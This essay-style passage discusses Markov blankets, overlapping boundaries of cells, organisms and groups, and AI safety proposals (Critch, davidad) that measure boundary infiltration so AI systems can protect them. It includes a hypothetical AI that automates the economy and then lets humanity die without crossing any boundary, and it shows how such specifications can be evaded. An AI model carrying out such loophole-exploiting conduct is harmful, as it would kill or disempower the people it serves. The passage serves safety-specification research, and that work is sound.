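In a much simplified bacterium, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of metabolism from drifting away. Metabolism also makes the pumps that bring in the food it needs. These processes form two self-maintaining loops that cross, {metabolism, membrane} and {metabolism, pumps}. Crossing loops are likely to be common in living things, because two loops cross whenever they share a process and neither contains the other. If the processes have no states in common, the surface layers of single processes still fit into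 one tree, but the surface layers of the loops need not.

López-Díaz and Gershenson replace the single hierarchy with a collection of partly nested and partly overlapping blankets, which they call a heterarchy. They define the blankets on a graph that changes with time, in which a variable has a separate entry for each moment it is updated and different processes run at different rates. They use Pearl's definition of a blanket, and listing moments separately lets them include feedback without directed loops. As a result, if a set of entries describes a process during one hour, its blanket includes entries for other processes and for the same process just before and just after that hour.

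Pearl's definition alone would give a blanket to any selection of entries. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also ask whether each candidate process receives disturbances through structures that really measure something, whether it affects the rest of the organism through structures that really control something, and whether its activity helps to maintain the processes that maintain it. A blanket describes a working interface if it passes these tests and is otherwise a statistical convenience.

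They also propose an experimental test of self-maintenance. An investigator disrupts a structure the system depends on and checks whether the system restores, replaces or works around it without outside help. This test gives a better argument for including the water boatman's bubble in the system than the insect's need for the bubble does. The insect maintains the bubble by holding it in place with its hairs and drawing fresh oxygen into it by breathing, although the water still has to supply the oxygen. The test would probably exclude the half-liver and kidney from the earlier example, since neither does much to maintain the other. It might exclude the whole liver too, because the rest of the body keeps the liver alive.

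López-Díaz and Gershenson call this programme preliminary and report no measurements on a living system. The questions about measurement, control and maintenance alone determine the boundaries, and the blankets describe the result. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept this order, in which biologists first identify a self-maintaining organisation and then use blankets to model its dependencies.

### Boundaries that organisms keep rebuilding

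Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, makes a more basic objection. Unlike machines, living things continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries and other components. Nave argues that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms, or of any model that captures what organisms need in order to exist, though they may exist somewhere in the world or only in models.

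Part of this objection is easy to answer. A cell replaces the molecules of its membrane, but a model does not need a variable for each molecule. Its variables can be concentrations at places on the membrane that remain as the molecules are replaced. If the places change too, the model can use a blanket whose members change over time, as López-Díaz and Gershenson do.

Clark gives a similar reply about larger changes. During metamorphosis, most of a caterpillar's body breaks down into undifferentiated cells before the butterfly forms, so no single blanket lasts through the insect's life. Clark therefore identifies the insect with the process that produces successive boundaries rather than with any one of them.

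A harder part of the objection remains. A model of what a cell needs in order to exist has to include the possibility that its membrane fails. In those states, the inside and the outside mix directly, so the condition of the membrane no longer screens them off from each other. Suppose a model gives the membrane a 99% chance of being intact, in which case it screens perfectly, and suppose that the inside and outside share 1 bit of information when it is broken. Given the state of the membrane, they then share

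$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \text{ bits}.$$

The cell has an excellent approximate blanket, but the blanket is exact only if we leave out the states in which the cell dies. This is a reason to think Nave is right about models meant to explain survival, although a biologist studying healthy cells can ignore the 0.01 bits.

Conditional independence also cannot distinguish a membrane that a cell constantly rebuilds from a plastic bag that lasts without being rebuilt. Supporters of the free energy principle know that cells maintain their boundaries, and Ramstead and colleagues note that a cell would otherwise decay into its surroundings. But in *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer complain that work on the principle tends to disregard the distinction between a system's structure (its actual components) and its organisation (the relations among them that must persist).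 A list of blanket variables describes structure. In their reply to Nave, López-Díaz and Gershenson concede the point and put organisation first.

Kiverstein and colleagues are more hopeful about the principle itself. Critics object that organisms have histories, with irreversible changes such as metamorphosis, whereas the principle describes systems that return to a steady state that keeps no trace of how they reached it. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that some systems are *metastable*, meaning they keep approaching stable patterns without settling into any of them, and that the principle may be able to describe these systems. As far as they know, nobody has yet built models that do this.

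### Which boundary is the real one?

One view of overlapping boundaries is that all of them are real. Ramstead and colleagues come close to this view when they treat blankets as an account of what counts as a system. The view allows boundaries to cross. In the chain of six coins, for example, the blankets of {2,3} and {3,4} cross, but both are properties of the same probability distribution.

Counting every group with a blanket as a real system would produce too many systems. Six coins can form 63 groups, and 32 of these have a proper outer blanket, including scattered groups such as {1,6}. If all 32 are real systems, being a real system means very little. One could require more than a blanket, such as self-maintenance, but then that further requirement, rather than the blanket, would determine which groups are real systems.

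Another answer is that only one of several overlapping systems is real. The best-known version comes from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. It assigns each set of elements a number, Φ, which measures how far the causal power of the whole exceeds that of its parts. Under the theory's *exclusion postulate*, only the set with the highest Φ among overlapping sets is a conscious entity.

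The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Clark quotes at length, has a related worry. If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, there are two overlapping agents, one with the notebook and one without. Hohwy calls this multiplication of agents unattractive, though not inconceivable. He thinks the lasting agent is most likely the ordinary organism, and he draws the boundary of its mind where sensory signals arrive and commands to the body leave.

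Only on this second answer do crossing boundaries lead to a contradiction, which needs three premises:

1. Any system with a proper blanket is real.
2. No two real systems overlap.
3. {2,3} and {3,4} overlap, and each has a proper blanket.

The third premise is a fact about the coins, so anyone who keeps the second must give up the first. The other two answers require rejecting the second. The second premise also rules out nested systems, so it excludes blankets of blankets as well as a family and a firm that share a member. Someone who accepts exclusion can still accept organs inside bodies by applying the rule only to minds.

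Markov blankets provide no way to rank overlapping systems, because a system either has a proper blanket or lacks one. Φ does rank them, but a small change can reverse the ranking. Suppose each person in a group has a Φ of 10, and better communication raises the group's Φ from 9.9 to 10.1. If only the overlapping system with the highest Φ counts as conscious, every member stops being a conscious entity, even though very little has changed inside anyone's head. The rule also needs a way to break ties, since in a ring of six identical variables {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} must have the same Φ. Clark objects to Hohwy's version of the rule because a human body already contains many self-maintaining systems, including its cells and gut bacteria, so there was never only one agent to protect.

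The remaining answer is that the real boundary is whichever one suits the model in use. Clark holds that no blanket is privileged and that we choose which to emphasise according to what we want to explain. For example, a surgeon replacing the lens of an eye cares about the border between the lens and the tissue behind it, which few other people need to consider. Bruineberg and colleagues support a cautious form of this view by distinguishing inference *with* a model from inference *within* a model. Scientists make inferences with a model when they use blankets to describe an organism. The claim that the organism itself makes inferences from behind its blanket puts the inference within the model. This second claim could establish where an organism really ends, but it needs philosophical premises that don't follow from the success of the mathematics.

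Crossing boundaries are harmless here too, since a sociologist may use one model for families and another for firms. The main objection is that an organism's boundary seems to matter whether or not anyone models it. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that a bacterium's distinction between food and poison comes from its own organisation and does not depend on an observer. A blanket chosen to suit a model can't explain that. It also can't settle disputes about the mind, as Clark admits. Asking whether a facial expression falls inside the mind's blanket only restates the question of whether it is part of the mind.

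This third answer still seems the most defensible for blankets themselves, provided that we don't exaggerate the modeller's freedom. A modeller chooses the variables and the system of interest, but the probabilities then determine whether a blanket screens that system off. In the six-coin example, {2,5} has no proper blanket, and two people using the same coins cannot reasonably disagree about that. They may still disagree about whether {2,3} or {3,4} is the system worth studying, or about whose boundary deserves protection, and blankets can't settle those questions.

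## Respecting boundaries at several scales at once

Some AI safety researchers hope to use Markov blankets to define what it means to protect a boundary. Andrew Critch makes a detailed proposal of this kind in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of living things, including the boundary of humanity as a whole. He speculates that very different agents could agree on norms about boundaries more easily than on most preferences, because ideas like cause and information mean much the same to everyone.

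### Measuring intrusion

Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The *viscera*, V, are the system's interior, and the *environment*, E, is its exterior. The boundary between them consists of an *active boundary*, A, which the viscera mainly control, and a *passive boundary*, P, which the environment mainly controls. These resemble the active and sensory states of a Markov blanket, but control need not be complete, so a receptor that responds to both a neighbour and the surroundings is no longer a problem. To count as living, the system must also make decisions that maintain this division.

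*Infiltration* is the information that passes from a system's exterior to its interior without going through its boundary. Critch defines it as

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\; E_t \;\big|\; V_t, A_t, P_t\big),$$

where I is conditional mutual information and Agg combines the time steps, for instance by taking their average or their maximum. Imagine someone who knows everything about the system at time t, including what its senses are registering. Infiltration is how much more they could learn about its interior and actions at the next step by also examining the environment.

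When infiltration is zero, the environment can still affect the interior, but only by way of the passive boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of the proposal, gives the example of light that reaches a person's eyes first and their brain afterwards. *Exfiltration* is the reverse flow, from the interior to the exterior without passing through the active boundary:

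$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1};\; V_t \;\big|\; A_t, P_t, E_t\big).$$

Reading someone's mind would be exfiltration, but listening to what they say would not.

Critch relates infiltration to prediction error. A *decision rule* predicts the system's next interior and actions from the system's present state alone. We can measure a rule's average error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best possible rule averages over the states the environment might be in, and its average error equals the infiltration at that step. Low infiltration therefore means that the system's behaviour depends little on anything beyond itself and its senses.

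The length of a time step affects measured infiltration, although Critch doesn't think the time resolution is crucial. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at each step, the passive boundary copies the coin one step later, and the viscera copy the passive boundary one step after that. Infiltration is zero. But if an observer records only every second step, the viscera seem to copy the coin directly, and infiltration is 1 bit. Comparisons of infiltration across scales should therefore use steps short enough to capture the fastest signals, even for larger systems, which tend to work more slowly than their parts.

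Infiltration also measures information rather than control. Suppose a device outside a cell sets the cell's interior to 0 at every step, whatever else happens. The interior is then perfectly predictable, so infiltration is zero even though the device has complete control. Infiltration could be positive only if the device were sometimes off. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the AI safety researcher davidad, who hopes to build safety specifications on boundaries, avoids this problem with a definition that considers what would have happened without the intruder's action. An action pierces a boundary if it makes the predictions of a model with that boundary worse relative to those of the best model that allows influences to cross the boundary.

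### Protecting the whole but not its parts

The viscera, active boundary and passive boundary of a two-cell organism each combine the corresponding parts of its cells. Each cell's environment includes the other cell.

Suppose a fair coin toss sets cell 1's interior at each step, and some process copies the result into cell 2's interior, bypassing its receptors. The organism's infiltration is 0, because nothing outside the organism affects its interior. Cell 2's infiltration is 1 bit, because examining cell 1 would let someone predict cell 2's next state with certainty instead of guessing. An AI system that respected only the organism's boundary would not count this copying as a violation.

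Something similar happens in real tissue, where many cells have *gap junctions*, channels that connect their interiors directly. As Michael Levin describes in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), an ordinary chemical signal arrives at a receptor, so it clearly comes from outside. But when a burst of calcium spreads through a gap junction, nothing marks where it began, so the receiving cell can't distinguish it from a burst of its own. Levin argues that this partial loss of boundaries helps cells form a larger self. On this view, the organism depends on infiltration between its cells. A modeller could bring the figure back to zero by counting the contents of the channels as part of the passive boundary, but this wouldn't change anything in the cells.

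The gap in protection also follows from de Vries's account of collective blankets, which treats the states that carry signals between members as part of the group's interior. Tampering with those signals from within the group therefore leaves the group's boundary intact. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) claims that nested blankets let each level keep a degree of autonomy while larger-scale dynamics constrain and coordinate it. Nested blankets permit this autonomy but don't guarantee it. Cell 2, for example, has no autonomy over its interior, even though it belongs to an organism with a perfect boundary.

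We can at least separate what a cell suffers from its own organism from what it suffers from the world beyond. Write $S_i$ for everything in cell i at the present step and $N_i$ for its viscera and active boundary at the next step, and let E now be the world outside both cells. Cell 2's infiltration is then

$$I(N_2;\, S_1, E \mid S_2) = I(N_2;\, S_1 \mid S_2) + I(N_2;\, E \mid S_1, S_2).$$

The first term on the right comes from cell 1, and the second comes from the outside world. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for mathematics that can describe cases where a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. The term for cell 1 captures one crude version of this but misses many others. For example, a manager who dominates employees by talking to them adds nothing to that term, because speech reaches them through their ears.

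### Protecting the parts but not the whole

Respecting both cells' boundaries doesn't necessarily protect the organism's either. Let e be a fair coin outside the organism, tossed afresh at each step, and let k be a fair random bit that arises only during the transition to the next step. Cell 1's interior becomes k, and cell 2's becomes k XOR e. Even given the entire present state of the world, each cell's next interior is still a fair coin toss, so each cell's infiltration is 0. But the two interiors together reveal e, so the pair's infiltration is 1 bit. This is the XOR example for unions, now spread over two moments.

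The example works only because k is not part of the present state of anything. If k already existed outside the pair, both intrusions would be visible:

| What the interiors become at each step | Infiltration of cell 1 | Of cell 2 | Of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1: a new coin toss; cell 2: a copy of cell 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Cell 1: new noise k; cell 2: k XOR e | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
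| The same, with k already present outside | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

In general, protecting both cells does protect the pair if the cells' next states are independent given the present state of everything. To prove this, we first split the pair's infiltration with the chain rule:

$$I(N_1, N_2;\, E \mid S_1, S_2) = I(N_1;\, E \mid S_1, S_2) + I(N_2;\, E \mid S_1, S_2, N_1).$$

The term for $N_1$ is no larger than cell 1's infiltration, which also includes whatever cell 2 reveals. For the term with $N_2$, we have

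$$I(N_2;\, E \mid S_1, S_2, N_1) \le I(N_2;\, E, N_1 \mid S_1, S_2) = I(N_2;\, E \mid S_1, S_2) + I(N_2;\, N_1 \mid S_1, S_2, E),$$

and here $I(N_2;\, E \mid S_1, S_2)$ is no larger than cell 2's infiltration. Putting these together,

$$\text{Infil}_{\text{pair}} \le \text{Infil}_1 + \text{Infil}_2 + I(N_1;\, N_2 \mid S_1, S_2, E).$$

The last term is the noise the cells share. It is zero if their next states are independent given the present, and in that case the pair has no infiltration when neither cell has any. In the XOR example the term is 1 bit, which accounts for all of the pair's infiltration.

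The same argument extends to larger groups by adding one member at a time. The independence it requires is a common assumption, and is implied by any causal diagram whose arrows run only from one time step to the next. When shared noise appears, the model usually omits a common cause or uses time steps long enough for something to arise and reach both cells within a single step.

This bound implies that if nobody infiltrates any person, and there is no shared noise, then nobody infiltrates any family, firm or nation that consists only of those people. A commenter on *Agent membranes* asks about a fully remote company, whose only coherent membranes are "a level down", around its employees' bodies. Protecting these membranes is enough if the company consists only of its employees. But it may also include shared files that are outside everyone's body. Someone who alters them infiltrates the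 company without infiltrating any employee, so the files need protection too, as if they were another member.

Small leaks are more dangerous, because they can add up across a group. Suppose an outside bit reaches a million voters without going through their senses. Each votes yes with probability 51% if the bit is 1 and 49% if it is 0. Each voter's infiltration is about 0.0003 bits, which is below any practical threshold. But the expected number of yes votes is either 510,000 or 490,000, with a standard deviation of about 500, so the bit decides the result, and the electorate's infiltration is almost exactly 1 bit. A tolerance that is harmless for individuals can therefore let an outside influence control the group.

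Exfiltration has no similar bound. Suppose both cells contain the same secret bit, and it leaks into their surroundings. Cell 1's environment includes cell 2, which already contains the secret, so the leak reveals nothing new about cell 1 and its exfiltration is zero, as is cell 2's for the same reason. The pair's exfiltration, however, is 1 bit, even without shared noise at the moment of the leak. Redundancy causes the problem, as it does with copied variables and the union formula. To keep a shared secret private, a group therefore needs its own boundary.

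### Ending a group without entering it

*boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes crossing a boundary from destroying it. Injecting someone with harmless saline solution violates their boundary, while injecting poison dissolves it. The same difference holds between stealing from a house and burning it down, and between entering a closed country illegally and overthrowing its government. A commenter adds that repeated violations can amount to dissolution, as when so many people cross a closed border that the country can no longer enforce its laws.

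In all these examples, somebody crosses a boundary, but a group can also end without any crossing. Suppose a rival choir talks to each member of a choir of twenty and persuades them all to leave, and a week later the choir no longer exists. The invitations reach the members through their ears, which belong to the passive boundary, and each member's decision then depends only on that member's own state. Infiltration is zero for every member and for the choir as a whole.

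No measure of infiltration can detect this, however sensitive, because no information went around a boundary. Such a measure also can't distinguish a rival that offered better music from one that spread lies about the conductor. That difference matters to the singers and may determine whether ending the choir was wrong. One commenter in the *Agent membranes* discussion notes that a group's membrane can dissipate without this being a failure for the individuals in it.

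An AI could also kill all of humanity without crossing anyone's boundary. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* describes a hypothetical AI that automates the economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it, so everyone dies. Davidad accepts that destroying a person's sources of food would almost surely not pierce their boundary. He therefore wants to add a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food, to the rules against intrusion.

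Critch comes closer to covering dissolution by requiring that a living system's decisions keep the system going. He asks for a decision rule that continues to describe the system over a period of time. But if each member of a choir follows the rule "sing with the choir until you get a better offer", that rule still describes them as the choir breaks up. To count the break-up as a failure, we would have to exclude such rules in advance, which already assumes that the choir should survive.

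One could measure a group's survival directly. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) defines individuals, which may be nested, as units that carry information from the past into the future. A choir's present membership and repertoire predict much about its future ones, and that predictability would disappear if the members left. The measure would show that the choir had ended, but not whether anyone was wronged.

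A larger system can also dissolve because its members stop influencing each other. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin describes cancer in these terms. Cells cut off from the signals that bind them into a network go back to behaving like single-celled organisms, which multiply and move wherever conditions suit them. Sealing every gap junction would reduce the infiltration between cells, but on Levin's account it would also risk breaking up the body.

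### When scales conflict

Infiltration can be badly misleading when measured at the wrong scale, as viruses and the immune system show. Another commenter on *Agent membranes* asks whether a viral infection violates a cell's boundary, since cells generally let viruses in, much as they let in nutrients. If we count whatever is attached to a cell's receptors as part of its passive boundary, both can enter without infiltration. A killer T cell, however, can destroy an infected cell by making pores in its membrane that let in destructive enzymes, which is infiltration. An AI that minimised the infiltration of cells could therefore let the virus in and stop the immune response.

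T cells can also kill an infected cell without infiltration, by binding to a receptor that triggers the cell's own death programme. So even someone who cares only about the cell has reason to consider more than the measure.

*Getting traction* quotes davidad's view that protecting boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the patient's Markov blanket. If we also protected the boundaries of tissues, a tumour that invaded neighbouring tissue would violate them, but an AI would have to cross the patient's own boundary to stop it.

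Some conflicts of this kind require no sacrifice, because there is no need to choose between a cell and the body if the cell can rejoin it. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* challenges the assumption that cancer cells are irrevocably broken and must be killed, citing evidence that embryonic and regenerating tissue can reprogram them. Salamanders have plenty of cells capable of rapid growth, yet they resist cancer. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, extends the comparison with cancer to the harms that people and AI systems impose on each other. It defines these harms by the scale of the goals that each pursues. This may help with harms that cross no boundary, but it gives up the attempt to do without goals.

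When a group expels a member, the infiltration can be zero on both sides. A club can tell Ana to leave and change the locks without touching her body or bypassing her senses, though she may lose her friends or her livelihood. Davidad thinks that enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside would probably pierce their boundary, because we ordinarily model people as able to move around. By the same reasoning, expulsion might pierce a member's boundary if it took away a freedom that every ordinary model of a person includes, such as access to the only source of water, but losing access to a club's tennis courts would not.

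### Do two friends form a new being?

Whichever overlapping boundaries are real, a protector also has to decide which groups have a claim to protection. In the *Agent membranes* discussion, one participant asks whether two friends who work well together form an aggregate being with a new membrane to protect. The reply is that people do not value most of the possible blankets. The participant accepts this but proposes giving most of the weight to individual humans and some to friendships, families, companies and cities.

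To decide whether a group is an agent, Kulveit suggests asking whether it helps to model the group as having beliefs and goals, as it often does for a corporation. A review published with his post gives a more exact test, in which a group's joint choice must be the single best one for some combination of beliefs and goals. Suppose two people each choose heads, tails or the toss of a coin, and both choose to toss. Each may have a good reason, such as a belief that the other would exploit any fixed choice. But the pair could have picked any of the four results directly. Tossing both coins gives the average value of those results, so at least one of them is at least as good, and tossing can't be the single best choice. The two people are therefore agents separately but not as a pair.

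The test is too easy to pass in other cases. If each person had simply chosen heads, some goal would make that the pair's best choice, even if they were strangers in different cities. Passing the test shows only that the pair *could* be pursuing a goal.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) sets a stricter condition. A coarse causal model that treats the group as one decision-maker must be a valid abstraction of a detailed causal model of its members. The paper also contains a first theorem for ruling out agency at the group level from facts about the level below. The theorem uses the idea of an independent mechanism, a rule of behaviour that stays the same however the rest of the system works. This suggests that a better question about the friends is whether they would change their joint habits if those habits stopped serving them both. The paper leaves to future work a fuller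 theory of when group agency does not emerge.

Even a perfect test for agency wouldn't settle the friends' case, because a group can clearly be an agent, as a cartel can, without having a claim to protection. The friends' individual boundaries already protect the pair from infiltration if there is no shared noise. Treating the friendship as a separate being would mainly add protection against dissolution, which could give it a claim against a friend who wants to leave.

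### Four rules for a protector

The broadest rule is to protect every scale. For infiltration alone, protecting the smallest parts is enough, since the bound then covers every group they can form. But in a body, that would mean closing the gap junctions and disabling the immune system. One could instead protect only the blankets that pass López-Díaz and Gershenson's tests for a working interface. Having fewer blankets to protect would help, but an infected cell might still pass the tests, so the conflict with the immune system could remain.

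Ranking the scales gives definite answers when their boundaries conflict. *Formalizing «Boundaries»* in effect puts people first, because it defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a *human* blanket. Under that definition, the immune system is allowed to kill infected cells, and a choir can't forbid its members to leave. But the ranking doesn't settle conflicts between two people. It also leaves out animals, and a commenter on *Agent membranes* worries that whoever decides whose boundaries count could leave out some humans too, such as those outside a particular state.

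Putting groups first is more dangerous. In the same discussion, another commenter argues that an AI built to do what a group wants has no inherent reason to spare any individual in it, just as what is best for a man named Dave could turn out to kill every one of his cells. The comparison seems right, and the copied cell shows how individuals could be killed without any damage to the group's boundary.

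We can compromise between scales by minimising a weighted sum of the infiltration of individuals and groups, but this counts some intrusions more than once. If someone infiltrates Ana by 1 bit, every group that contains her normally has 1 bit of infiltration too. If she belongs to ten protected groups, the intrusion counts eleven times, whereas it would count once for a hermit. We could count only the infiltration of a group that exceeds the total for its members, but by the bound, there is never any excess unless noise is shared. Weights for groups therefore make more sense for dissolution than for infiltration.

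A weighted sum also permits trade-offs between people. In the discussion of *Getting traction*, the test case is killing Hitler in 1940. A rule to "minimize net boundary violations" would allow it, but the participant who suggests this rule is uneasy about how close it comes to utilitarianism. Anyone who wants boundaries to be firm limits on what an AI may do to one person for the sake of others has reason to share that unease.

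Consent explains some cases that the other rules handle badly. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Information passes directly between their interiors, but neither violates the other's boundary, because each follows the other's decision rule. Surgery on a willing patient is similar. Consent can also matter when there is no infiltration. The same participant suggests that if the AI that stops maintaining the economy had promised to support people, breaking the promise would take something from them.

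Consent is only as good as the process that produces it. A commenter on *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* describes membranes as filters managed by an agent, and notes that someone who manipulates the agent can get harmful things through. Davidad calls advertising a weak point of the whole approach for a similar reason, and considers forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all as one remedy.

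Consent also fits some scales better than others. A cell can't consent to its own destruction, so the patient has to decide for it. A group can consent only through its members, who may disagree. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026) gives a formal example of this difficulty. It represents agents as probability distributions over outcomes and shows that combining them can leave every member strictly better off when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are only two. In that model, a choice between keeping a member and expelling them can never strictly benefit everyone, though adding a third option might.

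For people and their groups, the most workable arrangement seems to be giving individuals priority over groups and allowing exceptions when those individuals consent. Protecting each person also keeps intruders out of their groups, but it doesn't cover shared files, shared secrets or leaks too small to notice. Members can decide whether their group should continue, provided that nobody deceives or coerces them. Judging whether someone has done so requires a theory of fair persuasion, because lies and honest arguments reach people through the same senses.
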